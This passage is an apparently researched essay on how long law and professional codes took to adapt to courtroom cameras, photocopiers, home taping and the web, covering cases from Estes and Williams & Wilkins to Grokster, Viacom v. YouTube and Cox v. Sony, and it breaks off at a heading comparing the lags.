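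Cameras became smaller and quieter and no longer needed special lighting. In 1977 Florida began a one-year experiment that let stations film trials without the defendant's consent. The state's supreme court then made the change permanent. The rules allowed one television camera in a fixed position and forbade recording private conversations between lawyers and clients.

The next case reached the Supreme Court from Florida. Noel Chandler and Robert Granger, two Miami Beach policemen, had burgled a restaurant. An amateur radio operator overheard them on their walkie-talkies and recorded the conversation. Stations broadcast less than three minutes of the trial, all from the prosecution's side. In *Chandler v. Florida* (1981), the justices unanimously upheld the convictions. Chief Justice Burger relied on Harlan's opinion to read *Estes* narrowly, and held that the Constitution did not forbid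 states to experiment with cameras. A defendant could still win an appeal by showing that the coverage had made the trial unfair.

By then more than half the states allowed cameras in some courts. The ABA was slower to change. In 1979 its governing body rejected a proposal to relax the ban, but it accepted one in 1982, the year after *Chandler*. The profession had banned cameras long before the Supreme Court acted against them, but relaxed its ban only after the Court had allowed them. All 50 states now allow cameras in at least some courtrooms, though the conditions vary widely.

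| Who made the rule | Ban on cameras | First relaxation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | 1937 | 1982 | 45 |
| England and Wales (Court of Appeal) | 1925 | 2013 | 88 |
| US federal courts (criminal cases) | 1946 | none | at least 80 |

In 1925, ten years before the Hauptmann trial, Parliament made it an offence to take photographs in court in England. Broadcasters could film in the Court of Appeal from 2013, and in 2022 they first showed a judge passing sentence in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. They still cannot film witnesses or juries there.

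American federal courts have tested cameras twice in civil cases. In the first test, from 1991 to 1994, the Federal Judicial Center found that judges became more favourable to cameras after experiencing them, and its researchers recommended wider use. The Judicial Conference, the body of judges that sets policy for the federal courts, rejected the recommendation because of the possible effect on witnesses and jurors. In 1996 it let each appeals court decide whether to allow cameras, but in 2016, after a second test in 14 trial courts, it again left the general policy unchanged.

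Rule 53 still bars photography and broadcasting in federal criminal cases. The Supreme Court has streamed live audio of its arguments since 2020, but it does not allow cameras. Since 2023, federal trial judges have been able to let the public listen remotely to some civil hearings when no witness is testifying.

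## Photocopiers and home tape recorders

Broadcasters were easy to find, so songwriters could sue them and the government could license them. Photocopiers and cassette recorders let millions of people make copies in offices and homes, where copyright owners could not see them. The first successful office copier came out in 1959. American courts took 14 years from then to decide whether a library could photocopy journal articles for researchers, and 35 to decide whether a company could. Meanwhile, librarians and teachers mostly followed guidelines that scholars and educators had negotiated with publishers.

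### The agreement of 1935

The Copyright Act of 1909 had no exception for libraries, but librarians photographed pages for readers. In 1933 Robert Binkley, a historian who chaired a committee of scholars on research materials, asked the Copyright Office about libraries' legal position. According to the Section 108 Study Group's *Overview of the Libraries and Archives Exception in the Copyright Act* (2005), the acting head of the office replied that a library plainly infringed copyright if it reproduced an entire work.

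Binkley's committee wanted Congress to write an exception. The National Association of Book Publishers saw the merit of single copies for scholars but would not support a bill, because it thought the necessary provisos would make the exception useless. Instead, in June 1935, the two sides signed what became known as the Gentlemen's Agreement. The agreement let a library make one photographic copy of part of a book or periodical for a scholar who stated in writing that he wanted it for research, in place of borrowing the volume or copying it by hand. The library could not make a profit and had to warn the scholar that he was liable for any misuse.

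The agreement had no legal force, and any publisher could still sue. It also didn't address loans between libraries. Binkley himself observed that it protected what libraries had done so far, but not what they might do later.

Librarians still treated it as the rule. The American Library Association put its terms into a code in 1941 and relied on them again in a 1952 code on interlibrary loans. Medical librarians made a similar arrangement in the late 1940s, after the library that became the National Library of Medicine discovered it had copied a complete copyrighted book. The library's director considered formal contracts with publishers but settled for another gentlemen's agreement, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM in ’68* (2018). No publisher sued a library over photocopying until 1968.

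### The office copier

Chester Carlson, who worked in a patent department and was tired of copying documents by hand, made the first dry photocopy in 1938. More than twenty companies turned his invention down (Deschamps-Marquis, 1999, *Influence of Copyright on the Emergence of New Technologies*). The small company that eventually developed it, later called Xerox, brought out the 914 copier in 1959. By 1966 Xerox estimated that Americans were making 14 billion copies a year, according to the Copyright Clearance Center.

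In 1961, only two years after the Xerox 914 came out, the head of the Copyright Office proposed a rule allowing libraries to give a reader a single copy of an article for his own research, much as they already did. Authors called the proposal a "grave threat" to their rights. Librarians opposed it too, because they feared that a statute would freeze what they were allowed to do while the machines were still improving. The office tried a similar clause in a 1963 draft bill and then gave up, saying the technology was changing too fast for any specific rule to last.

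Some people still underestimated the copier. In 1965 Charles Gosnell of the American Library Association told Congress that copying one page at a time could never compete with a publisher's printing press on cost or quality. When asked what his association would do if copying could compete, he called the idea "impossible".

### A lawsuit over eight articles

Williams & Wilkins, a medical publisher, sued the US government in 1968 over photocopies made by the National Library of Medicine and the library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The National Library of Medicine filled about 120,000 requests with photocopies in 1968, and the NIH library made about 93,000 copies of articles in 1970. But both had limits based on the old agreements. They normally supplied only one copy of one article per request, up to about 50 pages.

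The suit concerned eight articles. The National Institutes of Health estimated that it would have owed the publisher about $300 for a three-month test period, according to Time's *Copying v. Copyright*. In 1972 the trial commissioner, James Davis, ruled for the publisher, finding that the copying was not fair use. Williams & Wilkins then offered the government a licence at five cents a page, but the government refused. Libraries also refused to pay, and decided not to renew their subscriptions to the company's journals. That October, the publisher withdrew its demand for royalties.

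The U.S. Court of Claims reversed the commissioner by four votes to three in *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973). Judge Oscar Davis found no proof that photocopying had hurt the publisher, since subscriptions to the four journals had risen substantially between 1958 and 1969. He thought that if the libraries stopped copying, researchers would read fewer articles rather than buy many more journals, and medicine would suffer. He also noted that 13 other countries had statutes that would allow this kind of copying. One was Britain, whose Copyright Act of 1956, passed three years before the Xerox 914 appeared, let libraries supply single copies of articles.

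The judge also cited the 1935 agreement, which did not bind Williams & Wilkins but showed what people had widely considered acceptable under the 1909 act. The trial commissioner had dismissed the agreement because photocopying had since become much cheaper and faster. His objection was reasonable, but the majority could point to the libraries' limits on copying as evidence that the libraries had not simply copied whatever the new machines allowed.

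Judge Davis hoped the ruling would be a "holding operation" until Congress acted. The publisher appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four in *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975), with Justice Blackmun taking no part. The justices gave no reasons, and the tie left the lower court's ruling in place without setting a precedent for other courts.

### What Congress wrote in 1976

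The 1976 Copyright Act does contain provisions about photocopying, contrary to the article on the Copyright Clearance Center's website. Section 107, which put fair use into the statute for the first time, gives "multiple copies for classroom use" as an example of a possible fair use. Section 108, which is largely about library copying, lets a library open to the public or to outside researchers give a reader one copy of an article or a small part of a book for private study. The library must display a copyright warning and cannot copy "systematically", for example by sharing one subscription among several branches. The section also protects libraries from liability when readers use an unsupervised copying machine, if the machine carries a notice.

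This mistake affects the measured lag. Patry's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc* is more accurate in saying that Congress addressed photocopying in these sections without resolving it. Libraries had a detailed rule 17 years after the Xerox 914, but neither section made clear whether a company could copy articles for its employees or whether a shop could copy book chapters for students.

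Congress left some of the details to outside groups. A national commission on new technology drew up guidelines on loans between libraries, under which a library could generally obtain no more than five copies a year of articles from the last five years of any one journal. Authors, publishers and educators negotiated separate guidelines for classrooms. A teacher could copy a prose article for a class if it was shorter than 2,500 words. For a longer work, the limit was an excerpt of 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever was less. There also had to be too little time to ask for permission once the teacher had decided to use the work. Both sets of guidelines appeared in congressional reports, but neither was part of the statute.

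### When the minimum became the maximum

By their own terms, the classroom guidelines set "the minimum and not the maximum" that fair use allowed, so a professor could in principle exceed them and still be within the law. University and law teachers' associations had told Congress that the limits were too strict for higher education, but the House report included the guidelines.

In *Academic Library Reserves, Photocopying, and the Copyright Law*, Stedman wrote in 1978 that librarians had become wary of publishers' guides to the new act, which he called advocacy documents. In 1982 several publishers sued New York University, some of its professors and a local copy shop. The university settled the next year by adopting the classroom guidelines as its policy. Professors who wanted to copy more than the guidelines allowed needed permission from the publisher or approval from the university's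 lawyers. Other universities adopted similar policies.

Kenneth Crews, a law professor and copyright adviser to universities, later argued that people had mistaken such guidelines for the law. His criticism seems fair, because a university could be confident that nobody would sue if it stayed within the limits, but not if it relied on the four factors of fair use. Cautious administrators therefore had a good reason to treat the guidelines' minimum as a maximum. The 1935 agreement had constrained librarians less, since it largely protected what they were already doing.

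The guidelines also influenced courts. Kinko's, a chain of copy shops, sold students "course packs" of readings that their professors had chosen. Eight publishers sued, and in March 1991 Judge Constance Baker Motley ruled against the company in *Basic Books, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphics Corp*. Kinko's had copied substantial excerpts for profit without paying the publishers. Motley held that the classroom guidelines did not cover a commercial copier, but as NINCH's *Fair Use* points out, she did not rule that every course pack was illegal.

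Kinko's had to pay $510,000 in damages and, under Motley's final order that October, $1,365,000 in legal fees and costs. Students noticed the ruling within days. In a notice printed in April, Kinko's (1991) apologised to them for trouble getting that term's course packs and promised to comply with the ruling.

Most competing copy shops began paying permission fees, but James Smith, who owned a shop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused. The federal appeals court that heard his case called him "something of a crusader" in its *Court of Appeal Decision* (1996). His lawyers argued in their *Reply Brief* that the classroom guidelines "are not the law". He lost eight to five. The majority noted that even the shortest excerpt at issue, about 8,000 words, far exceeded the guidelines' limit of 1,000. Although the judges did not claim that the guidelines bound Smith, they used a minimum negotiated for teachers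 to show how far his shop had exceeded it.

In 2014, 38 years after the guidelines appeared, another federal appeals court held that they did not have the force of law and that judges should not treat them as a limit on fair use. The case concerned digital course readings at Georgia State University.

### Paying for copies

Congress had encouraged publishers to find an easy way to sell permission for copying that went beyond fair use. The Copyright Clearance Center opened for this purpose in 1978, when the new act took effect. At first, companies reported each copy and paid the publisher's fee. In the 1980s the Center added an annual licence that let a company copy any journal in the Center's catalogue.

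Texaco bought some permissions from the Center, but far fewer than its copying seemed to require. In 1985 the American Geophysical Union and other publishers sued the company. Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists, and to keep the trial manageable the two sides agreed to examine the files of one picked at random, Donald Chickering. The publishers chose eight articles he had copied from the *Journal of Catalysis*. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc*, Judge Leval (1992) ruled that the copying was not fair use.

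The federal appeals court in New York agreed, by two votes to one, in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994). The majority objected that Chickering had mostly filed the articles for possible later use, which saved Texaco from buying more subscriptions. But they found only weak evidence that the publishers had lost many subscriptions, so they had to decide whether lost licence fees also counted as harm to the market.

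The Court of Claims had refused to count such fees in 1973. It reasoned that a publisher can demand a fee only if the copying is unfair, so a court that treats the missing fee as proof of unfairness has assumed its own conclusion. The *Texaco* majority acknowledged this danger, because anyone who copies anything could in theory pay for a licence. It therefore counted only fees from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Authors do not normally sell critics permission to quote them in a review, for example, so a critic's failure to pay would not count. But companies were already buying licences for journal articles through the Clearance Center. The judges concluded that copying without payment was less fair when there was a practical way to pay.

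Judge Jacobs, dissenting, thought this was still circular, because a market for photocopying licences could exist only if companies needed licences, which was the question before the court. The majority's test does distinguish working markets from imaginary ones. But companies presumably bought some of their licences because they feared losing a case like this one, and many more bought them after Texaco lost, so the ruling enlarged the market that the judges had cited as a reason for it.

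The Center was not a party to the case, as it notes in *History of CCC and Relevance to the Texaco Case*, but it benefited greatly. Texaco settled in May 1995 for a seven-figure sum and agreed to take annual licences. According to Neal (2014), the Center later paid half of the publishers' legal costs in the Georgia State case. Neal, a librarian, told Congress that many of his colleagues were troubled to see the Center use fees from academic libraries to sue a university.

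The judges amended their opinion in December 1994 and again in 1995. They limited it to systematic copying by an institution and left open whether a researcher could make copies for personal use. When the Center asked federal agencies to buy licences, the Justice Department advised that official photocopying would often be fair use, but not always (Moss, 1999, *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"*).

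| Who was copying | First ruling | Last major change | Years from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries, for researchers | 1973 | 1976 | 14 and 17 |
| Copy shops, for students | 1991 | 1996 | 32 and 37 |
| Companies, for their scientists | 1992 | 1994 | 33 and 35 |

The Clearance Center's article puts the lag for photocopying at 36 years, counting to the 1995 version of *Texaco*. That figure is fair for companies but roughly double the lag for libraries.

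### Taping at home

People who taped music at home had no association to negotiate guidelines for them. Philips introduced a combined radio and cassette recorder in 1966, the year Rosenblatt and Singer start their count for home taping. Owners could record songs off the air, copy their own records to play in the car, or copy a friend's record instead of buying it. By the end of the 1970s, a study for the federal body that set copyright fees found that a fifth of Americans taped music at home. Record companies objected, but suing millions of customers was impractical.

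The first major case was about television. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and Universal and Disney sued the company the following year. (Rosenblatt and Singer date the suit to 1978.) The studios argued that people who taped their programmes were infringing copyright, and that Sony was responsible because it sold them the recorders. A federal appeals court agreed in 1981.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Justice Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary product is not liable for customers' infringements if the product is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". He found two such uses. The first was taping programmes whose copyright owners did not mind, among them Fred Rogers, who made a popular children's series and testified for Sony. The second was "time-shifting",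 or taping a programme to watch it once later, which was what most viewers did. Stevens held that time-shifting was fair use even if the owner objected, because it was private and non-commercial, the public could already watch the broadcasts free, and the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

Justice Blackmun, who had taken no part in the library case, wrote the dissent. He argued that viewers were copying whole works without creating anything new, and that the studios needed to prove only potential harm. The justices' papers show that he began writing an opinion for a majority in 1983, but he lost that majority and the Court ordered a second hearing.

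Rosenblatt and Singer end their count with this decision and give home taping a lag of 18 years. That is probably too short for music. The Court had ruled on recording free television to watch later, which offers little guidance on copying a friend's album to keep. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Rosenblatt and Singer mention but treat as unimportant, was clearer. It barred copyright suits against consumers for non-commercial copying of music on cassette recorders as well as digital ones. Counting to 1992 makes the settlement lag 26 years, although CDs had already begun to replace cassettes by then.

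### Levies on machines and tapes

A *levy* is a charge on recording machines or blank media that goes to copyright owners, so that people can make private copies without asking permission. American publishers suggested one for photocopiers in 1967, and record companies asked for one on tape in the 1980s. The electronics industry defeated bills, introduced in 1982, that would have legalised home taping in return for a charge of up to 25% of a recorder's wholesale price. The bills would also have raised the price of a good 90-minute cassette by about 30%.

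The record companies had more success with digital tape, which could make perfect copies. Sony introduced the format in 1987, and in 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued the company. The settlement led to the 1992 act. Manufacturers and importers agreed to pay 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank digital media. They also had to fit a system that let people copy an original recording but not make digital copies of that copy. The levy brought in little because few consumers bought the machines it covered.

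Germany had adopted a levy 27 years earlier. In 1955 its highest civil court held that people needed permission to tape protected music even at home. The composers' society then wanted the recorder trade to collect buyers' names, but in 1964 the court refused, partly because enforcement would mean intruding on private homes. In 1965 parliament allowed private copying and made manufacturers pay up to 5% of the sale price of each recorder. The law took effect in 1966, at the start of the cassette era, but Germans had been buying reel-to-reel recorders since the early 1950s.

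Austria put a levy on blank tapes in 1980, and France adopted one in 1985. That year Germany also extended its existing levy to blank tapes and photocopiers. A levy suited home copying because nobody had to find out what people had recorded, but people who recorded only their own voices had to pay it too.

Britain never adopted a levy on blank tape. The government proposed one in 1986 but then dropped it from its copyright bill. The resulting act of 1988 allowed people to record broadcasts to watch or hear later, but not to copy records. In 2014 ministers made it legal for people to copy music they had bought, with no compensation for copyright owners. The High Court struck down the change in 2015 because the government had not shown that any harm to the owners would be minimal. Copying one's own record onto a cassette is therefore still an infringement in Britain, 60 years after Philips's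 radio recorder made it easy to tape music at home.

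## The web: copying, uploads and professional use

Congress legislated for the web much sooner than it had for photocopiers or home taping. The web became a mass medium in about 1995, when the large American online services began giving subscribers access to it. By the end of 1998 Congress had passed laws on online indecency, on websites' liability for what users post, and on their liability when users infringe copyright. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions in 1997, but the other two laws are still in force. The copyright law left important terms undefined, so courts spent the next 15 years interpreting it, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court changed internet providers' legal position.

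### Users' posts and indecency

In 1991 a federal judge in New York compared CompuServe to a bookshop and held that it was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried but had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York state judge held Prodigy responsible for an anonymous message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive content. Online services were therefore fairly safe if they removed nothing, but removing some bad posts could make them liable for the ones they missed.

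Congress reversed the Prodigy ruling in February 1996, less than nine months after the judge issued it. Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The person who wrote a post can still be sued. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

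A federal appeals court interpreted Section 230 broadly in 1997. A hoaxer had posted notices on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number for orders. Zeran received death threats and complained that the company was too slow to remove the notices. The court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the notices. Most other courts followed this interpretation, so American law had a general rule on users' posts within about two years of the web reaching the public. The main change since then came in 2018, when Congress removed the protection for some sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions.

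Other parts of the Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where a child could see it. The government defended these provisions by citing a 1978 ruling that let the Federal Communications Commission restrict an indecent radio monologue. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the usual reasons for regulating broadcasters did not apply to the internet. The internet had no history of extensive government control and no shortage of frequencies, and unlike radio, it did not bring material into the home unrequested. The Act also did not define "indecent", and most non-commercial websites could not afford to check their visitors' ages.

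Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law that covered commercial websites and gave them a defense if they asked for a credit card or other proof of age. Courts blocked that law before it took effect, and the government's last appeal failed in 2009. But in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their users' ages. *Reno* still applies to outright bans, but 28 years after that decision the justices accepted a kind of age check that courts had rejected in the earlier cases.

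### Notice and takedown

Copyright needed a separate rule because Section 230 did not cover it. A former minister had posted Church of Scientology texts through Netcom, an internet provider. In 1995 a federal judge in California held that Netcom had not infringed copyright merely because its computers copied the posts automatically. It could still be liable if it knew that a post was infringing and did nothing.

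Congress built on that ruling in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the result a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. Services got a safe harbour from most liability for their users' infringements, and in return they had to help copyright owners stop those infringements.

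The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* lists four kinds of service that can qualify: those that carry data, those that store temporary copies to speed up delivery, those that host users' material, and those that link to other sites, such as search engines. All except the carriers have to follow a takedown procedure. For a website that hosts users' uploads, it works like this:

1. The copyright owner sends the website a notice identifying the work and the infringing copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the copy.
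2. The website promptly removes the copy or blocks access to it.
3. The website tells the user who uploaded it.
4. If the user thinks this was a mistake, he can send a counter-notice, in which he must also accept the authority of a federal court.
5. The website restores the material 10 to 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless the copyright owner has filed a lawsuit against the user.

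The website does not have to search for infringing uploads. But under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, it loses its protection if it fails to act after learning of one, or of facts that make the infringement "apparent". To keep its protection, it also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, and it must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts.

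The procedure encourages websites to remove uploads before checking whether they are lawful. A website that follows all five steps is protected from claims by both the user and the copyright owner, even if the upload turns out to be lawful. A lawful video can easily stay offline for two weeks. Users also take a greater legal risk than copyright owners. The user must swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The copyright owner swears only to having authority to act, although anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can be liable for damages.

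The law does not require websites to follow the procedure, but a website that ignores notices has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law. The safe harbour is therefore valuable only if the website might be liable under ordinary law, and Congress left the courts to decide when websites were liable.

### File-sharing

Napster, launched in June 1999, gave courts their first major test. Its program listed the music files on each user's computer in a central index. When someone searched for a song, Napster connected them to a user who had it, and the file passed directly between the two computers. Record companies sued Napster that December.

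In February 2001 a federal appeals court in California held that Napster was probably liable on two grounds. The first was *contributory infringement*, which the court defined as knowing about someone else's infringement and causing or materially contributing to it. The second was *vicarious infringement*, which means having the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Napster's central index mattered to both. The company compared its users to the people who taped television programmes in *Sony v. Universal*, but the judges replied that those people had kept their tapes at home, while Napster's users offered their files to strangers. The network shut down that summer.

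Programmers then wrote file-sharing software that needed no central index. Each user's computer held part of the index, so the company that distributed the program could say it did not know what people were copying. Rosenblatt and Singer note that some of these companies also moved to places American courts could not easily reach. Kazaa's owner was incorporated in Vanuatu, and Grokster was based on the Caribbean island of Nevis.

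Grokster won in the appeals court in 2004 but lost unanimously in the Supreme Court the next year. Justice Souter borrowed a rule from patent law that makes a company liable for infringement it *induces*, or deliberately encourages. Grokster and a similar company, StreamCast, had pursued Napster's former users and did not try to filter out copyrighted files. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. After *Grokster*, a company could no longer avoid liability simply by designing its software so that it didn't know what users were copying. Most of the other networks closed or settled. LimeWire held out until a judge ordered it to shut down in 2010, and it later agreed to pay record companies $105 million.

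Another dispute was over services that let people play their own music from several devices. In 2000 the website MP3.com let users listen online to any CD they could show they owned. A federal judge in New York ruled against it that year, largely because the company had copied tens of thousands of CDs onto its own servers without permission. Its founder, Michael Robertson, tried again in 2005 with MP3tunes, an online "locker" where users uploaded their files themselves. Capitol Records sued in 2007. In 2011 Judge William Pauley held that the lockers qualified for the safe harbour, but he found MP3tunes liable for failing to remove some songs after receiving notices about them.

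Rosenblatt and Singer treat Pauley's ruling as the point when the law on digital files settled, because Apple, Google and Amazon were introducing their own lockers. That date is open to question, because in 2016 a federal appeals court set aside his finding that MP3tunes qualified for the safe harbour, ruling that he had defined a "repeat infringer" too narrowly. The reversal seems to have had little practical effect, since many listeners had by then switched from collecting files to streaming.

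### YouTube

YouTube opened to the public in 2005 and had about 50 million users by the time Google bought it in late 2006. Many of them uploaded television clips and music that they did not own. In February 2007 the media company Viacom sent YouTube a single notice covering more than 100,000 videos, and YouTube removed nearly all of them by the next business day. Viacom sued for $1 billion the following month. Because YouTube had removed the videos when notified, Viacom had to show that it should have acted without being told.

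Viacom argued mainly that YouTube's managers knew the site was full of infringing clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010, holding that the DMCA required knowledge of particular clips and that general awareness was not enough. An appeals court agreed on that point in 2012 but sent the case back, because some internal emails suggested that employees had known about specific clips, and because deliberately avoiding such knowledge might count as having it. In 2013 the judge ruled for YouTube again, since Viacom could not show which of the clips in the lawsuit YouTube had known about. The companies settled in 2014.

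Meanwhile, YouTube had developed a system that did more than the law required. Under a 2006 deal with Warner Music, it began to compare uploads with numerical "fingerprints" of Warner's recordings. When its Content ID system finds a match, the copyright owner can block the video or take a share of the advertising revenue. Most of the music industry made similar deals but disliked the terms. A streaming service such as Spotify needs a licence before it can offer a song, so record companies can refuse a low price. They have a much weaker negotiating position with YouTube, which can offer a user's upload until somebody objects. The industry calls the resulting difference in royalties the "value gap".

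In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that court rulings had tilted the DMCA's balance towards online services. It recommended that Congress reconsider how much a service must know before it loses the safe harbour. Congress has not done so. Two proposals to require more of services also failed. The first, which failed in 2021, would have made them keep infringing works off their sites permanently after one notice. The second, which failed in 2022, would have made them use approved recognition technology.

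### Streaming royalties

Streaming services had trouble finding out whom to pay. They got permission for recordings from the record companies. For the compositions, they could use the compulsory licence of 1909, but had to obtain it one song at a time. By the late 2010s they were receiving tens of thousands of new tracks a day. The record companies usually did not say who had written the songs, and no complete list of songwriters and their publishers existed.

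The first licensed services opened in 2001 and hired agencies to match recordings to compositions. A bill to create a single licence for everything failed in 2006, when streaming brought in too little money for the parties to agree. As streaming became the industry's main source of income in the mid-2010s, songwriters noticed that payments were missing and sued. One publisher, Wixen, claimed at least $1.6 billion from Spotify.

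The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced song-by-song licensing with a blanket licence, which a non-profit, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, has run since 2021. Streaming services fund the collective and send it royalties and records of what people played. The collective matches recordings to compositions and pays the publishers and songwriters. The Act also limited what copyright owners could recover for the services' past licensing mistakes if they sued after 2017, which gave the services a strong reason to support it. The House passed its version by 415 votes to none.

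Congress took 17 years from the first licensed services to fix this problem, although the basic solution had been available since at least 2006. It waited until the existing system was failing nearly everybody, as it had with radio frequencies in the 1920s.

### Europe's answer on uploads

European Union law originally treated uploads much as American law did. Under a 2000 directive, a website that hosted users' material was generally not liable if it removed illegal items once it knew about them. The music industry wanted a stronger rule for YouTube and similar services, and got one in Article 17 of the April 2019 copyright directive.

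Article 17 makes a large upload service directly responsible for the copyrighted works that its users share. The service must try to obtain licences. If it cannot get one, it avoids liability only if it makes "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified, removes infringing copies when notified, and tries to stop them from reappearing. Small services less than three years old have lighter duties. Users keep the right to upload quotations, criticism and parody.

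Critics objected that services could comply only by filtering uploads automatically, and that filters would block lawful videos. Poland challenged the article on this ground. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the article in 2022 but warned that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression. Governments had until June 2021 to write the directive into national law, and Poland was the last to finish, in 2024.

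According to Rosenblatt and Singer, the main effect of Article 17 within the EU has been higher royalties from YouTube and other services. Their evidence comes largely from music publishers' representatives, who have an interest in presenting the law as a success, but the claim is plausible because an upload service that needs a licence in advance has less power to dictate the price. The American safe harbour and Article 17 cover the same videos on the same website, so the different rules reflect a different choice about who should pay for policing uploads.

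### Cox v. Sony

Record companies next turned to internet providers. One provider, Cox Communications, has about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. It could close an account after 13 notices, but in that period it closed only 32 accounts for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills.

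A Virginia jury found Cox liable in 2019 for the infringement of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, as Stohr reported in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. Cox could not use the safe harbour because a court had ruled that it did not qualify for that period. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the damages and the finding of vicarious infringement, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept providing internet service to customers it knew were infringing.

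The Supreme Court heard the case, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, in December 2025 and ruled unanimously for Cox in March 2026, though the justices disagreed about why. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

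Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that earlier cases had left room for other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She agreed that Cox should win, but only because the record companies could not prove that Cox meant to help infringers. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy. She thought this would consign the safe harbour to "obsolescence", because internet providers would have no liability left for it to protect them from. Thomas replied that the DMCA only created defences and had never made providers liable for serving known infringers.

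Sotomayor better explains what Congress expected in 1998. It is hard to see why legislators would have offered internet providers protection in exchange for disconnecting repeat infringers if the providers were already safe from liability. But Thomas's reading fits the wording of the statute, which says that a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against its other defences.

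The ruling changed law that had seemed settled. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which courts had applied to Napster in 2001. Napster might well lose again, since the justices did not change vicarious liability. The ruling immediately affected companies that only provide internet access. Van der Sar, in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, reports that record companies dropped similar lawsuits against other providers, and that the provider RCN has asked a New Jersey judge to end what it calls the last one.

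The position of websites that host uploads is less clear. They can still be liable for vicarious infringement or for their own copying, so they have reasons to answer takedown notices. But a website that ignored a notice could now argue that knowing about an infringing upload does not make it a contributory infringer. Lawyers also disagree about how far the decision reaches. In *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, Bercu (2026) disputes the Copyright Office head's view and denies that the ruling gutted copyright law or told providers to ignore infringement. The 2013 YouTube decision therefore no longer looks like a secure end date for the law on uploads. For internet providers, the last major change came in 2026, 27 years after Napster.

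### Lawyers' email and journalists' codes

Lawyers had to decide whether ordinary email was private enough for their clients' secrets. In the mid-1990s, ethics committees in South Carolina and Iowa advised lawyers not to email confidential information without the client's consent or some other safeguard. South Carolina's committee changed its mind in 1997. The ABA settled the general question in March 1999 with Formal Opinion 99-413, about four years after the web reached the public.

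The ABA concluded that lawyers could use unencrypted email because people could reasonably expect it to stay private. Someone might intercept an email, but the same was true of letters and phone calls, and interception was illegal. Most lawyers therefore did not need to change anything. For highly sensitive information, lawyers had to discuss the method of communication with the client and follow the client's instructions.

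In 2012 the ABA amended its model rules to deal with technology more broadly. The comment on competence now says lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The commission that proposed this wording said it added no new duty, since lawyers already had to be competent. The ABA also added a rule requiring lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to clients' information. Together, these changes made it harder for lawyers to excuse a leak or a mishandled electronic file by saying they did not understand computers. Most states have adopted the comment, and since 2017 Florida has required lawyers to take three hours of technology training every three years.

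That year the ABA also revised its advice on email. Lawyers could still send most messages without encryption, but some messages would need it. Lawyers had been able to apply the ABA's 1999 opinion without knowing much about email. Under the 2017 opinion, they had to assess the risk themselves by considering how sensitive the information was, how likely a breach was and what extra protection would cost.

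The Society of Professional Journalists revised its code in 1996, a year after the web became a mass medium, but the revision was not mainly about the web. In the new code, the society told journalists to minimise harm, for instance by taking care before naming young suspects or victims of sex crimes, and to be accountable by admitting mistakes and correcting them promptly. These principles applied online as well as in print, but the code included little specific guidance on publishing online stories, which could be changed at any time and found years later.

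The society addressed those problems when it next revised its code, in September 2014. The code now states that "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". Under the code, journalists should update and correct a story throughout its life, give readers access to source material where appropriate, and consider the long-term effects of publishing material that may stay available permanently. Four months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had recognised a "right to be forgotten" by search engines. The American code went less far. It does not require journalists to take down old stories, and the society has no power to punish those who ignore the code.

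## The lags side by side

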